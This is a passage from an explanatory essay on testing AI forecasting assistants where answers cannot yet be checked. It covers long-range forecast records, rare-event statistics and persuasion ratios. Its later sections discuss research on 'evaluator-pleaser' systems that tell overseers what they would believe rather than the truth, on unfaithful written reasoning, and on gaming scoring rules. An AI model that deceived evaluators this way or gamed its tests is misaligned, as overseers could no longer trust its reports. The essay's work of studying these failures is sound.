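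In 72 cases, a participant gave the right answer although the model had initially chosen the wrong one. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer in the conversation. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. The remaining 12 included slips, prior knowledge and apparent luck. Catching contradictions takes skill, but Recchia and colleagues warn that it won't work on a model whose mistakes are consistent with each other.

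The researchers also tested whether good questioning carries over to new questions. They gave GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation and asked it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 other questions. GPT-3.5 got 75% of these right by itself, and participants would have earned a bonus if their strategy had raised its accuracy by ten points. Nobody's strategy did, though one person's came close, at 84.9%. That person had held unusually long conversations, and the researchers suspect that the length gave the model more chance to correct itself.

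The second study gave people more time and better sources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and half also received GPT-4's list of points to research. Those with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it. Legal, medical and language experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help.

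Another ten people did the same research without AI and also got 73%. This group was very small and the researchers did not assign it at random, so the true gain from assistance could be well above or below zero. But two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers.

After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. A donor could make the same mistake with FutureSearch's 7% forecast for colds by trusting it more after confirming that more than 200 viruses cause colds. The number of viruses would be the same if the right forecast were 15%.

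Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when checking details does justify accepting an AI's claim. Each check needs a known chance of exposing the claim if it is false, whatever the AI answers. Their example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has to meet 1,000 requirements and breaks 50 of them. Checking one requirement at random exposes the problem 5% of the time, and the chance of missing it in 59 checks is

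0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

More checks also give the person more chances to make a mistake. If someone wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule passes all 59 only about 55% of the time (0.99⁵⁹). Nobody can tell the donor how often a wrong forecast for 2040 would fail a check of its sources.

People may add more if they concentrate on the cases where the assistant is weak. A review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues cite, found that when the AI was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone, and when the person was better, they usually did better together than either did alone. In the experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters checked the factual accuracy only of texts on which the model's confidence was 75% or lower. This division makes sense if the model is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low,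 as that model was. A tester can check this on resolved questions, but not yet on forecasts for 2040.

### Arguments that work better for the truth

The trials above compare whole assistants or formats. In *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, Davidson (2023) proposes studying types of argument instead. He calls a type symmetric if it persuades people of falsehoods almost as well as of truths, and asymmetric if it is much better at persuading them of truths. His example of an asymmetric type is deductive reasoning.

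Researchers would start with claims that they, but not the participants, know to be true or false. One AI would argue for both kinds of claim, and the participants would decide what to believe. A second AI would look for features, recognisable to people, that distinguish the arguments for true claims from those for false ones. Simpler AIs would then point out these features to people judging new claims. Because people can understand the features, they can check samples of the AIs' work. One product of this research would be the AI Finnveden proposes, which warns about arguments that work equally well for true and false conclusions.

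The value of an argument type depends on its persuasion ratio, which is the share of people it convinces when the claim is true divided by the share it convinces when the claim is false. Suppose that one type convinces 70% of people when the claim is true and 65% when it is false. If people hear it for 100 true claims and 100 false ones, they will typically be convinced of 70 true claims and 65 false ones. The probability that a claim is true, given that this type of argument convinced someone, is

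70 / (70 + 65) ≈ 52%

Starting from even odds, being convinced has taught that person almost nothing. Suppose another type convinces 60% when the claim is true and 20% when it is false. Its persuasion ratio is 3, and the probability is

60 / (60 + 20) = 75%

The second type is less persuasive but much more useful. An assistant that developers trained only to convince people would choose the first.

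For other starting points, a person multiplies the starting odds by the ratio. Someone who gives a claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then finds an argument of the second type convincing should move to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%. Accepting the claim just because the argument was of a good type would be a mistake.

Davidson also wants to measure how often an AI uses a type of argument when it is lying compared with when it is telling the truth. This ratio can cancel out the persuasion ratio. Suppose an AI uses the second type of argument for 10 of 100 true claims and 30 of 100 false ones. It convinces people of 60% of those true claims and 20% of those false ones, which is 6 of each. A person convinced by this type of argument would then be right only half the time, even though its persuasion ratio is still 3.

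### Whether the ratios hold on other topics

Davidson's proposal would help with uncheckable questions only if a ratio measured on one topic holds on another, and an average can hide large differences between topics. Suppose the second type of argument convinces 60% of people of true claims on every topic, but convinces 5% of people of false claims about history and 35% of false claims about policy. If both topics are equally common, the average for false claims is 20%. Starting from even odds, a reader who is convinced should then be about 92% confident in a claim about history and 63% confident in one about policy. A reader who used the overall figure of 75% would be too confident about policy.

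The ratio probably depends on how much the audience knows, because people who know a subject can reject false arguments that would convince a beginner. It may also depend on whether people can check what they read. Citing exact figures may help true arguments more than false ones in history, where a reader can look the figures up, but not when the figures are projections for 2040. The ratio may also depend on which AI is arguing, since Khan and colleagues found that judges believed stronger AI consultants more often, including when the consultants were wrong.

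The ratio can also change because people use it. If they start to trust arguments of the second type, an AI trying to persuade them of something false has an incentive to produce arguments that look like that type. Davidson expects this and proposes repeating the process, with both the persuading and detecting AIs improving. He does not expect the approach to work for superintelligent AI.

He also worries that some misleading tactics may work only in particular contexts, and that tests elsewhere would miss them. He suggests testing in a wide range of settings, ideally with claims very similar to those AIs make in actual use and with the people who oversee those AIs. Wei Dai asked whether the proposal would work for philosophy, where people don't have a list of claims known to be true or false.

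Measuring the ratio separately for each topic takes a lot of data. Suppose researchers test 50 true and 50 false claims on a topic, with one person judging each, and the arguments convince people of 30 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones. The estimated ratio is 3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 5.5. If a claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the probability that it is true once someone is convinced could be anywhere from 62% to 85%. With 500 claims of each kind and the same proportions convincing people, that range narrows to 71% to 78%.

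Researchers can't measure the ratio on uncheckable questions. They can only measure how much it varies across topics where they know the answers, ideally by predicting it for a topic they left out and then checking the prediction. If it stayed between 2.5 and 3.5 on twenty very different topics, a reader would have some reason to rely on it for the twenty-first. If it ranged from 1 to 12, being convinced by such an argument would be weak evidence on any new topic.

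## Longer horizons, rare events and a different mix of questions

The third premise is that what worked on the past questions also works on the target questions. This can fail even if the assistant and its users stay the same, because the mix of question types may differ between the two sets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant improves people's Brier scores by 0.03 on familiar short-run questions and worsens them by 0.02 on unprecedented ones. If 90% of the questions in a trial are familiar, the average gain is

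0.9 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.025

Someone who mostly needs help with unprecedented questions, and has only 10% familiar ones, gets

0.1 × 0.03 − 0.9 × 0.02 = −0.015

The tester would correctly find that the assistant helps, but this user would be better off without it. With these numbers, the assistant helps on average only if more than 40% of the questions are familiar.

Real question sets can be dominated by a few topics. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions from 2024. More than half were about security and defence, and nearly all of those came from one database of armed conflicts. Only 297 were about health or biology, and 215 of those came from templates filled in with Wikipedia data. Half of the questions from Polymarket were about sport. A donor who wants to know about colds in 2040 would find few similar questions in this set.

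A test with an uneven mix of questions can still be useful. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, includes a great many dog breeds, yet models trained on it learn features that also help with other pictures. Paleka and colleagues see little evidence so far that skill on forecasting benchmarks carries over in this way.

### When reweighting works

A tester can sometimes correct for a different mix of questions by reweighting, which means measuring the gain separately for each kind of question and then averaging the gains in the proportions the user expects. In the example, reweighting changes the misleading 0.025 to the correct −0.015 without a new trial.

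The correction becomes imprecise when the past set has few questions of the kind that matters. Suppose the trial had 200 independent questions, 20 of them unprecedented, and the gain varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.10. The estimate for the user's mix then depends almost entirely on those 20 questions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.02, so the tester can't tell whether the assistant would help or harm this user. The 200 questions give an estimate about as precise as 25 questions drawn from the user's own mix would.

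If the past set has no unprecedented questions, reweighting fails completely. The user's average gain is 0.003 + 0.9*g*, where *g* is the gain on unprecedented questions, and the trial doesn't measure *g*. The tester could assume that *g* is also 0.03, but the trial was supposed to test that assumption.

Reweighting also depends on sorting the questions by whatever affects how much the assistant helps. A tester who sorts by topic would group a question about a treaty on fishing quotas with one about a treaty to slow down AI. If the assistant's help depends on how many comparable past cases it can find, a good result on fishing treaties is weak evidence of how much it will help with the AI treaty. Sorting by topic can also hide differences in horizon, since a past set may contain many questions about disease but none that took fourteen years to resolve.

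### What old long-range forecasts can teach

People have been making long-range forecasts for decades. Luke Muehlhauser examined their record in 2019 for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, and found that he could learn little from it.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not define "reliable". A 1967 forecast was precise about how many Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000, but two sources for the true figure disagreed substantially. Few forecasters gave probabilities. Muehlhauser could also rarely compare their results with those of a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, so a forecaster who made only easy predictions could look very good.

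Muehlhauser found better data on shorter horizons from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the superforecasters. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at telling which events would happen. Superforecasters were substantially better than chance, and about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with their accuracy falling fairly slowly over longer periods, but the data stop at about a year.

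Paleka and colleagues recommend that developers of AI forecasters also report results by horizon. This would show how quickly accuracy falls over the first year, but a user interested in 2040 would still have to extrapolate over the remaining thirteen years. Training may make that extrapolation riskier. They point out that if developers train a model on events in date order, to stop it learning outcomes too early, the model mostly practises predicting what comes next. Models trained only on old text could allow direct tests over longer periods, but they are still much weaker than current assistants.

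### Forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997, the last of which resolved in 2022. He asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked about secessions and border changes. The results appear in Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. The table shows mean Brier scores, where lower is better.

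| Subject | Horizon | Share of events that happened | Always giving that share as the forecast | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
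| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores got worse as the horizon grew, partly because more events happen in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder to score well on. The fourth column helps to correct for this by showing the score of a forecaster who knew how often such events would happen but gave every country the same probability. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error over 25 years was still half that forecaster's. On borders, the experts' error was about a third lower than that forecaster's over five years, but only about 12% lower over 25.

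The subject of a question mattered at least as much as its horizon. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a further analysis of the same forecasts, measures how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a change that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 even over 25 years, while the score for borders was 0.86 over five years. A user therefore can't estimate an assistant's accuracy at longer horizons by taking its one-year score and subtracting a fixed amount for every extra year.

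A short test can also hide skill. Over five years, the nuclear experts scored 0.02, the same as a prediction that no country would change its status. Over 25 years, they scored 0.05, while the no-change prediction would have scored 0.12. Their knowledge of which countries were likely to build a bomb showed up in the scores only after enough countries had built one.

Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from this. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects on which forecasters had a fair chance, and did not ask questions such as who would be president of the United States in 25 years.

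There were even fewer surprises than people. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and Pakistan's tests in 1998 followed India's. The main statistical comparison between experts and non-experts uses 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon, but many depend on the same few events. The experts' advantage is therefore less certain than its p-value of under 0.001 suggests.

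The forecasts also provide some evidence on compounding a short-run risk over a longer period. Most people who gave a change at least a 10% chance within five years raised that figure less for 10 and 25 years than a constant risk would imply. The nuclear experts came closest to compounding and were also the most accurate. This fits the idea that the practice carries over to long horizons, but the experts also knew more about nuclear weapons, and forecasters weren't randomly assigned to use compounding. If the yearly risk had suddenly changed, compounding the old risk would have misled them.

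### Short-run accuracy and views about 2100

For questions more than 25 years ahead, a user might hope to rely on whoever has been most accurate so far. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, some as far ahead as 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The two groups discussed their reasons for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

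By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasters' accuracy on those questions with their views on long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate forecasters were about as likely as inaccurate ones to be worried about risks up to 2100, so short-run accuracy gave no reason to side with either the more worried or the less worried forecasters.

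Short-run accuracy may still be useful over the long run. Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, so the institute could test only whether accurate people held different views, not whether those views were right. The test was also weak. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 of a standard deviation, and 38 questions measure a person's skill imprecisely, which pushes any correlation towards zero. Even with all 169 people in the comparison, a correlation below about 0.15 would not have been statistically significant.

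Forecasters could also score well on the resolved questions by expecting little to change. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Someone who scored well by expecting no change would have little ability to recognise the rare case of drastic change, which is what people asking about threats to humanity most want to know about.

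### Telling 1% from 3%

Many of the most important uncheckable questions are about unlikely events. For someone deciding whether to fund a project, a 3% chance of success is worth three times as much as a 1% chance, but it takes a great many outcomes to tell the two apart.

Suppose an assistant gives a 1% chance to each of a large number of events, and a tester suspects that the true rate is 3%. The tester wants no more than a 5% risk of rejecting the assistant's figure if it is right, and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the rate is really 3%. The usual approximation for the number of cases needed is

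*n* = [1.645√(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84√(0.03 × 0.97)]² / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 240

In 240 cases, the tester would expect two or three events if the rate is 1% and about seven if it is 3%. An exact calculation gives a slightly higher number of cases needed to distinguish these rates, about 260. Distinguishing 1% from 2.2%, the two forecasts Alexander received for an AI treaty, takes about 570.

These cases have to be independent, and each one takes fourteen years to resolve if the question has a fourteen-year horizon. The tester can collect them faster by pooling different subjects, such as treaties, epidemics and bankruptcies. But then a good result shows only that the assistant's 1% forecasts are right on average. It could be giving 1% to treaties that have a 3% chance and to bankruptcies that have almost none.

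The difference also barely affects the Brier score. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who always gives 3% has an expected score only 0.0004 worse than one who gives 1%. Paleka and colleagues show how this can distort a ranking. They imagine a test in which half the events have a 50% chance and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the 5% events perfectly, but does no better than the base rate on the 50% events, averages 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the 5% events, but has some skill on the 50% events, can average about 0.10 and rank higher.

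Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes, where a forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If a catastrophe occurs, someone who gave it 1% gets a penalty of 4.6 and someone who gave it 3% gets 3.5, whereas their Brier penalties would be 0.98 and 0.94. Logarithmic scoring gives forecasters a stronger reason to take small probabilities seriously, but the tester still needs hundreds of cases to find out which probability was right.

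Their own study can't show whether experts can make such fine distinctions. Forecasters had to choose from 0, 10%, 20% and so on, and were told to round down anything closer to zero than to 10%. About 65% of all answers were zero.

### Betting on one course of history

The calculation of 240 cases assumes that the outcomes are unrelated, but questions that depend on the same election have related outcomes.

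Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test has 100 questions about whether policies will happen next year, and the answers depend largely on an election with two equally likely winners. If one candidate wins, each policy has a 90% chance of happening, and if the other wins, each has a 10% chance. Two forecasters answer before the election. An honest forecaster gives every policy 50% and scores 0.25. A gambler assumes that the first candidate will win and gives every policy 90%. The gambler scores about 0.09 if that candidate wins and about 0.73 otherwise.

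On average the gambler does much worse, at 0.41. But if several of ten systems gamble in each direction, a gambler will almost certainly come first. Someone who then picks the winner to answer questions about 2040 will get a lucky, overconfident system.

Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had chosen his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than to make each one as accurate as possible. They don't know whether current AI systems do anything similar. A system could also do this by accident if training left it with a firm belief about something that decides many of the questions.

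Adding more questions about the same period helps less when their outcomes are correlated. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.05, 240 questions contain about as much information as 19 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would contain only as much as 20. To learn more, the tester needs questions from other periods of history, and for 25-year forecasts each period must be 25 years long.

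The tournament questions about AI show that a test may contain far fewer independent facts than questions. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI systems made on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while subject experts gave 24.6%. These count as four questions, but faster progress in AI than people expected would have made all four come out the same way, so missing them all is closer to one mistake than to four.

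Nuclear war is an extreme case. In 1997, Tetlock's nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, compared with 13% for non-experts. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the non-experts. The absence of a nuclear war is also weak evidence about the true risk. Even with a 5% risk every year, there would have been a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without one (0.95²⁵).

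### Why climate projections are easier to trust

Climate scientists also make projections for dates too far away to wait for. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later observations. Ten of them matched the observed warming. Some of the others were wrong because the modellers assumed higher or lower greenhouse gas emissions than actually occurred. When Hausfather and colleagues corrected for such differences, 14 of the 17 matched.

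All of these projections were for the same planet and the same few decades, so together they have the weakness just described. One long warming trend could make many models look good. The record is still persuasive because physics gives scientists a separate reason to expect that models that fit past decades will also fit later ones. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat in the laboratory, and it will absorb heat in the same way in 2070. The formal error bound depends on this kind of outside knowledge but can't supply it.

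The correction for emissions also separates two kinds of error. A model can be right about how the climate responds to carbon dioxide and wrong about how much people will emit. Physics supports projections of the climate's response over many decades, but it doesn't help predict emissions, which depend on politics, technology and prices. Most questions people would ask a reasoning assistant are more like predicting emissions.

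The rules of probability are the closest thing judgement has to laws of physics, because they hold over any period. If an assistant gives an event a 10% chance by 2030 and a 5% chance by 2040, we can tell it has made a mistake without waiting until 2040. But these rules only connect one probability to another. We can use them to calculate how a constant yearly risk adds up over fourteen years, but not to find out how large the yearly risk is or whether it will stay constant.

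Knowing what causes an event can help people forecast it further ahead. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions may explain most of what the nuclear experts predicted. These include whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether it believes its existence is threatened. They also include whether alliances could reassure it, and whether sanctions, military strikes or economic help could make it give up. A country also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes years to produce. These conditions changed slowly between 1988 and 2022, so what someone understood about them in 1988 was still useful much later.

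Tetlock and colleagues offer this as one possible reason why expertise helped with nuclear weapons and not with borders, where researchers know less about the causes. With only two subjects, the difference could have other explanations. If they are right, a user should trust an assistant's long forecast more when it depends on conditions that are likely to last. The forecast for colds partly does, because more than 200 viruses will probably still cause colds in 2040 and medicines will still have to go through trials. It is much harder to know how willing people will be to use a daily nasal spray after another pandemic.

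### A 1% forecast for an AI treaty

Alexander set aside the forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for a treaty between the United States and China because he thought the question was "outside the distribution" of things AI forecasters are probably good at. This was sound, because reweighting the past questions can't make up for the lack of similar treaties, and no record of forecasts about elections and short wars could show whether 1% was the right figure.

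But this is only a reason to give the forecasts less weight. It doesn't show that they are too low. A system working outside its experience could also overestimate the chance of a treaty, and the true chance could be 0.1%. To keep a higher estimate, Alexander needs evidence that a treaty is more likely than the forecasts suggest.

He writes in Astral Codex Ten that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. In the tournament, the experts also did better on the AI benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad, but they did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts had been more optimistic about both technologies, which helped their AI forecasts but hurt their green technology forecasts. Overall, the two groups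 were about equally accurate.

The treaty question also depends mostly on two governments. Someone who foresaw how fast AI would improve may have no special insight into whether Washington and Beijing will let each other inspect their data centres. Faster progress could alarm both governments into signing a treaty or make each more determined to win, and Alexander can't tell which from the experts' record on AI progress.

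We can test whether his reason is an excuse by asking whether he would also have told his readers to ignore a forecast he liked, such as 40%. He had just asked the same systems about colds in 2040, which is also far beyond the horizons on which anyone had tested them, and he took their agreement with a human superforecaster as a good sign. He would be more convincing if he had written down a rule before asking, for example to halve the weight he gives to any forecast that looks more than five years ahead or has fewer than ten comparable past cases.

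Even if he discounts the forecast heavily, he should still change his estimate. If he had thought the chance was 10% and gives his own estimate and the 1% forecast equal weight, his new estimate should be 5.5%. To stay at 10%, he would have to give the forecast no weight. He would have to be certain that whatever makes these systems good at predicting wars and elections is worthless for treaties, and his argument doesn't justify that certainty.

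The wording of the question matters too. Because Alexander specified cryptographic checks, an agreement that relied on ordinary inspectors would not count, even though many treaty campaigners might be delighted with it. If there were a 5% chance of any treaty to slow down AI, and one in five such treaties used cryptographic checks, the correct forecast would be 1%.

A low probability also doesn't by itself mean that the campaign is a waste of money. The campaigners need to know how much their work raises the chance of a treaty, and neither system gave them that figure. If their work raises the chance from 0.5% to 1%, and they believe a treaty would prevent a catastrophe, they could accept the forecast and keep campaigning.

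## Assistants that agree on every checked question and differ on the rest

The fourth premise is that the assistant behaves the same when nobody can check its answers. This premise can be false even if every past answer was right. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes two kinds of system that give the same answers wherever people can find out the truth and different answers elsewhere.

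In one example, an AI protects a diamond by operating a vault too complicated for its owners to understand. The owners can see inside only through a camera. They train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using simple situations in which they can tell what happened. They hope it will also answer honestly when a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera.

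The training could produce a truthful reporter, which reports what the AI has worked out about the vault. It could also produce an evaluator-pleaser, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If a thief tampers with the camera so well that nobody could notice, the truthful reporter's answer is that the diamond is gone, and the evaluator-pleaser's is that it is safe. A truthful reporter can still be wrong, because it reports only what the AI takes to be true.

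Rewarding a system for answers that people marked as correct can produce an evaluator-pleaser, even if the system has no motive to deceive anyone. For Intercept, a truthful reporter would give a 7% chance that colds will halve by 2040 if that is its best estimate. An evaluator-pleaser would give whatever number a well-informed donor would find reasonable, which might also be 7%. Both answers would fit the human superforecaster's estimate of 5 to 10%, so that agreement doesn't help the donor tell which kind of system produced the forecast.

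### A thousand right answers

Bayes' rule shows how much a test should change someone's mind about which kind of system they have:

odds after = odds before × P(results | truthful reporter) / P(results | evaluator-pleaser)

Suppose a donor thinks it three times as likely that an assistant is a truthful reporter as that it is an evaluator-pleaser. The assistant then answers 1,000 test questions correctly. The evaluators found the truth on every one, and both kinds of system know enough to answer them all. Each would therefore get 1,000 right answers with probability 1, and the donor's odds become

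3 × (1 / 1)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 3

The donor should still give the truthful reporter odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Another million questions of the same kind wouldn't change that. This holds even if the systems make mistakes on the test questions, provided they both make the same ones. Any set of results is then as likely from one system as from the other, so the ratio is still 1.

An assistant with a 99% chance of getting each question right would get all 1,000 right with a probability of only about 0.00004 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). So the donor can be nearly certain that the tested assistant is extremely good at such questions, but its answers don't help the donor tell which of the two systems it is.

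When evaluators make mistakes, training for the highest score favours an evaluator-pleaser over a truthful reporter. If they mark 20 of the 1,000 questions wrongly, a perfectly informed truthful reporter scores 980 and an evaluator-pleaser scores 1,000. Most forecasting questions leave little room for such errors because the outcome settles them. But developers also train assistants on people's ratings, and raters can make predictable mistakes, as Karvetski and colleagues' graders did by favouring longer rationales.

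In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of both results. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, any system that does as well as possible on the training objective under all conditions is an evaluator-pleaser. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluator-pleaser.

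This second theorem doesn't give the probability of that happening. It also applies only to training that doesn't favor some equally capable systems over others. Someone who expects a truthful reporter therefore needs a reason to think that training does favor some over others, or evidence other than the answers.

### Whether training favours the truthful reporter

An evaluator-pleaser has to model how people reason to work out what they would conclude, while a truthful reporter only has to translate what the AI already knows. If training tends to produce the simpler of two equally successful systems, it should be more likely to produce the truthful reporter. In Bayes' rule, this raises the odds of a truthful reporter before the test. A donor who finds the argument convincing might start at 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, and would still be at 9 to 1 after the 1,000 answers.

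Christiano and colleagues doubt that a preference for simplicity would always select an assistant that answers truthfully. The model of human reasoning needed to predict what people would say stays the same size however advanced the AI becomes, but the rules for translating the AI's knowledge into human terms may get longer. An AI that represented a room as a collection of atoms, for example, would need a complicated rule to say how many people were in it. At some point, predicting what people would say could be simpler than translating.

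Christiano and colleagues think rewarding fast answers is more promising. The truthful reporter can look up a conclusion the AI has already reached, while the evaluator-pleaser also has to work through a person's reasoning. This approach works only if the training questions make that reasoning slow to imitate.

Another idea is to reward systems whose answers vary more, since an evaluator-pleaser may keep giving the same reassuring answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how an evaluator-pleaser could earn this reward without becoming more truthful. It could vary its answers by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit what people saw.

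Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples show that these methods aren't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that evaluator-pleasers are common. Because the counterexamples only address the worst case, they are of little help to a donor who needs a probability.

### Looking inside the assistant

Friedl and colleagues' second theorem concerns training that depends only on a system's behavior. Two systems that behave identically may still work differently inside, and a developer may be able to see the difference.

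In the vault example, a truthful reporter can answer as soon as the AI has worked out that the thief takes the diamond. An evaluator-pleaser seems to have to wait until the AI has also worked out what the camera will show, so developers could penalise a system for drawing on the later stages of the AI's calculations. But if the thief disables the camera before deciding whether to take the diamond, what the owners will believe is settled first, and the evaluator-pleaser can answer before the truthful reporter.

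The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is the easiest internal evidence to read, but it may have little to do with how they reach the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) describes a study of leading open models in which 30 to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. In another experiment, researchers replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers interviewed for the article accepted that such findings may not hold for the newest commercial models. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning.

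Researchers can also look for the answer in a model's internal activity, using a simple classifier called a linear probe. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tried this on a set of language tasks in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Probes trained with correct answers were 72% accurate on average. Accuracy rose to 78% when the researchers first trained the model itself on answers that included many mistakes, then trained the probe with correct ones. Training the whole model on correct answers gave 82%. So a model trained on flawed answers can still represent the right ones in a form that is fairly easy to read.

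But the researchers needed correct answers to train the probe, which brings back the original problem. If the true answer matches the one evaluators would accept on every training question, the probe may have learned to detect either truth or what evaluators would accept.

### Questions that evaluators get wrong

A tester can separate the two systems with questions that evaluators get wrong but whose true answers come out some other way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a truthful reporter gets 80% of such questions right and an evaluator-pleaser gets 10% right. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the system is the truthful reporter by 8. Three right answers to unrelated questions would raise the donor's odds from 3:1 to 1,536:1, a far larger increase than after the 1,000 ordinary questions.

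Christiano and colleagues imagine getting such questions for the vault by having a trusted person secretly tamper with the camera and write down what really happened. Other people who watch the video would get the answer wrong, and so would a system that imitates them.

However, an evaluator-pleaser could imitate a better evaluator by working out what people would conclude if they thought of every trick a human operator might use. It would then pass this test too, and fail only when the deception relied on something no person understands. Harder questions rule out cruder evaluator-pleasers, but a test can only use questions whose answers somebody is able to find out.

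Live forecasting tests can show whether a system does more than repeat popular opinion, because people are often wrong about an event before it happens and everyone can see the outcome later. The bot that won the Metaculus Cup finished ahead of all the human entrants, which is some evidence that it did more than repeat popular opinion.

A forecaster could give its best estimate when an outcome will settle the question and a plausible answer when nothing will. It would score the same in every live test as a forecaster that always gives its best estimate. The two would differ on whether colds would have halved without Intercept's money, because no outcome will ever settle that question and its wording makes this obvious.

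### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Researchers can simulate uncheckable questions by withholding correct answers from a model during training. Burns and colleagues did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. Their method resembles sandwiching, except that a small model takes the place of the non-experts.

They first trained the small model on correct answers, then had it answer new questions, on which it made mistakes. They trained a much larger model on those flawed answers. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. Their measure is the share of the gap in performance that the larger model recovers:

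gap recovered = (large model, flawed answers − small model) / (large model, correct answers − small model)

Suppose the small model gets 60% right, the large one gets 75% after learning from it, and the large one could have got 90%. The large model has then recovered 15 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, or 50% of the gap. If it had copied the small model's answers, it would have recovered none of it.

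| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often above 50% for the largest models; about 25% with the weakest supervisor and strongest model | Rewarding confidence in the model's own answers, which raised the 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Training a series of steadily larger models |
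| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra practice on the conversations without the ratings, which added about 10 to 20 points |

The larger models almost always did better than their supervisor, an encouraging sign that an assistant could go beyond what its evaluators can judge. But they did worst on human preferences, the task most like judging open-ended advice.

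The larger models also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This is compatible with Friedl and colleagues' first theorem, under which learnable mistakes guarantee an evaluator-pleaser. The theorem applies to systems that match their training objective perfectly, whereas Burns and colleagues trained theirs briefly on limited data. They expect that with unlimited data the larger model would imitate the supervisor exactly. When the larger model and its supervisor differed greatly in size, accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell during training, which suggests that the larger model was learning the supervisor's mistakes.

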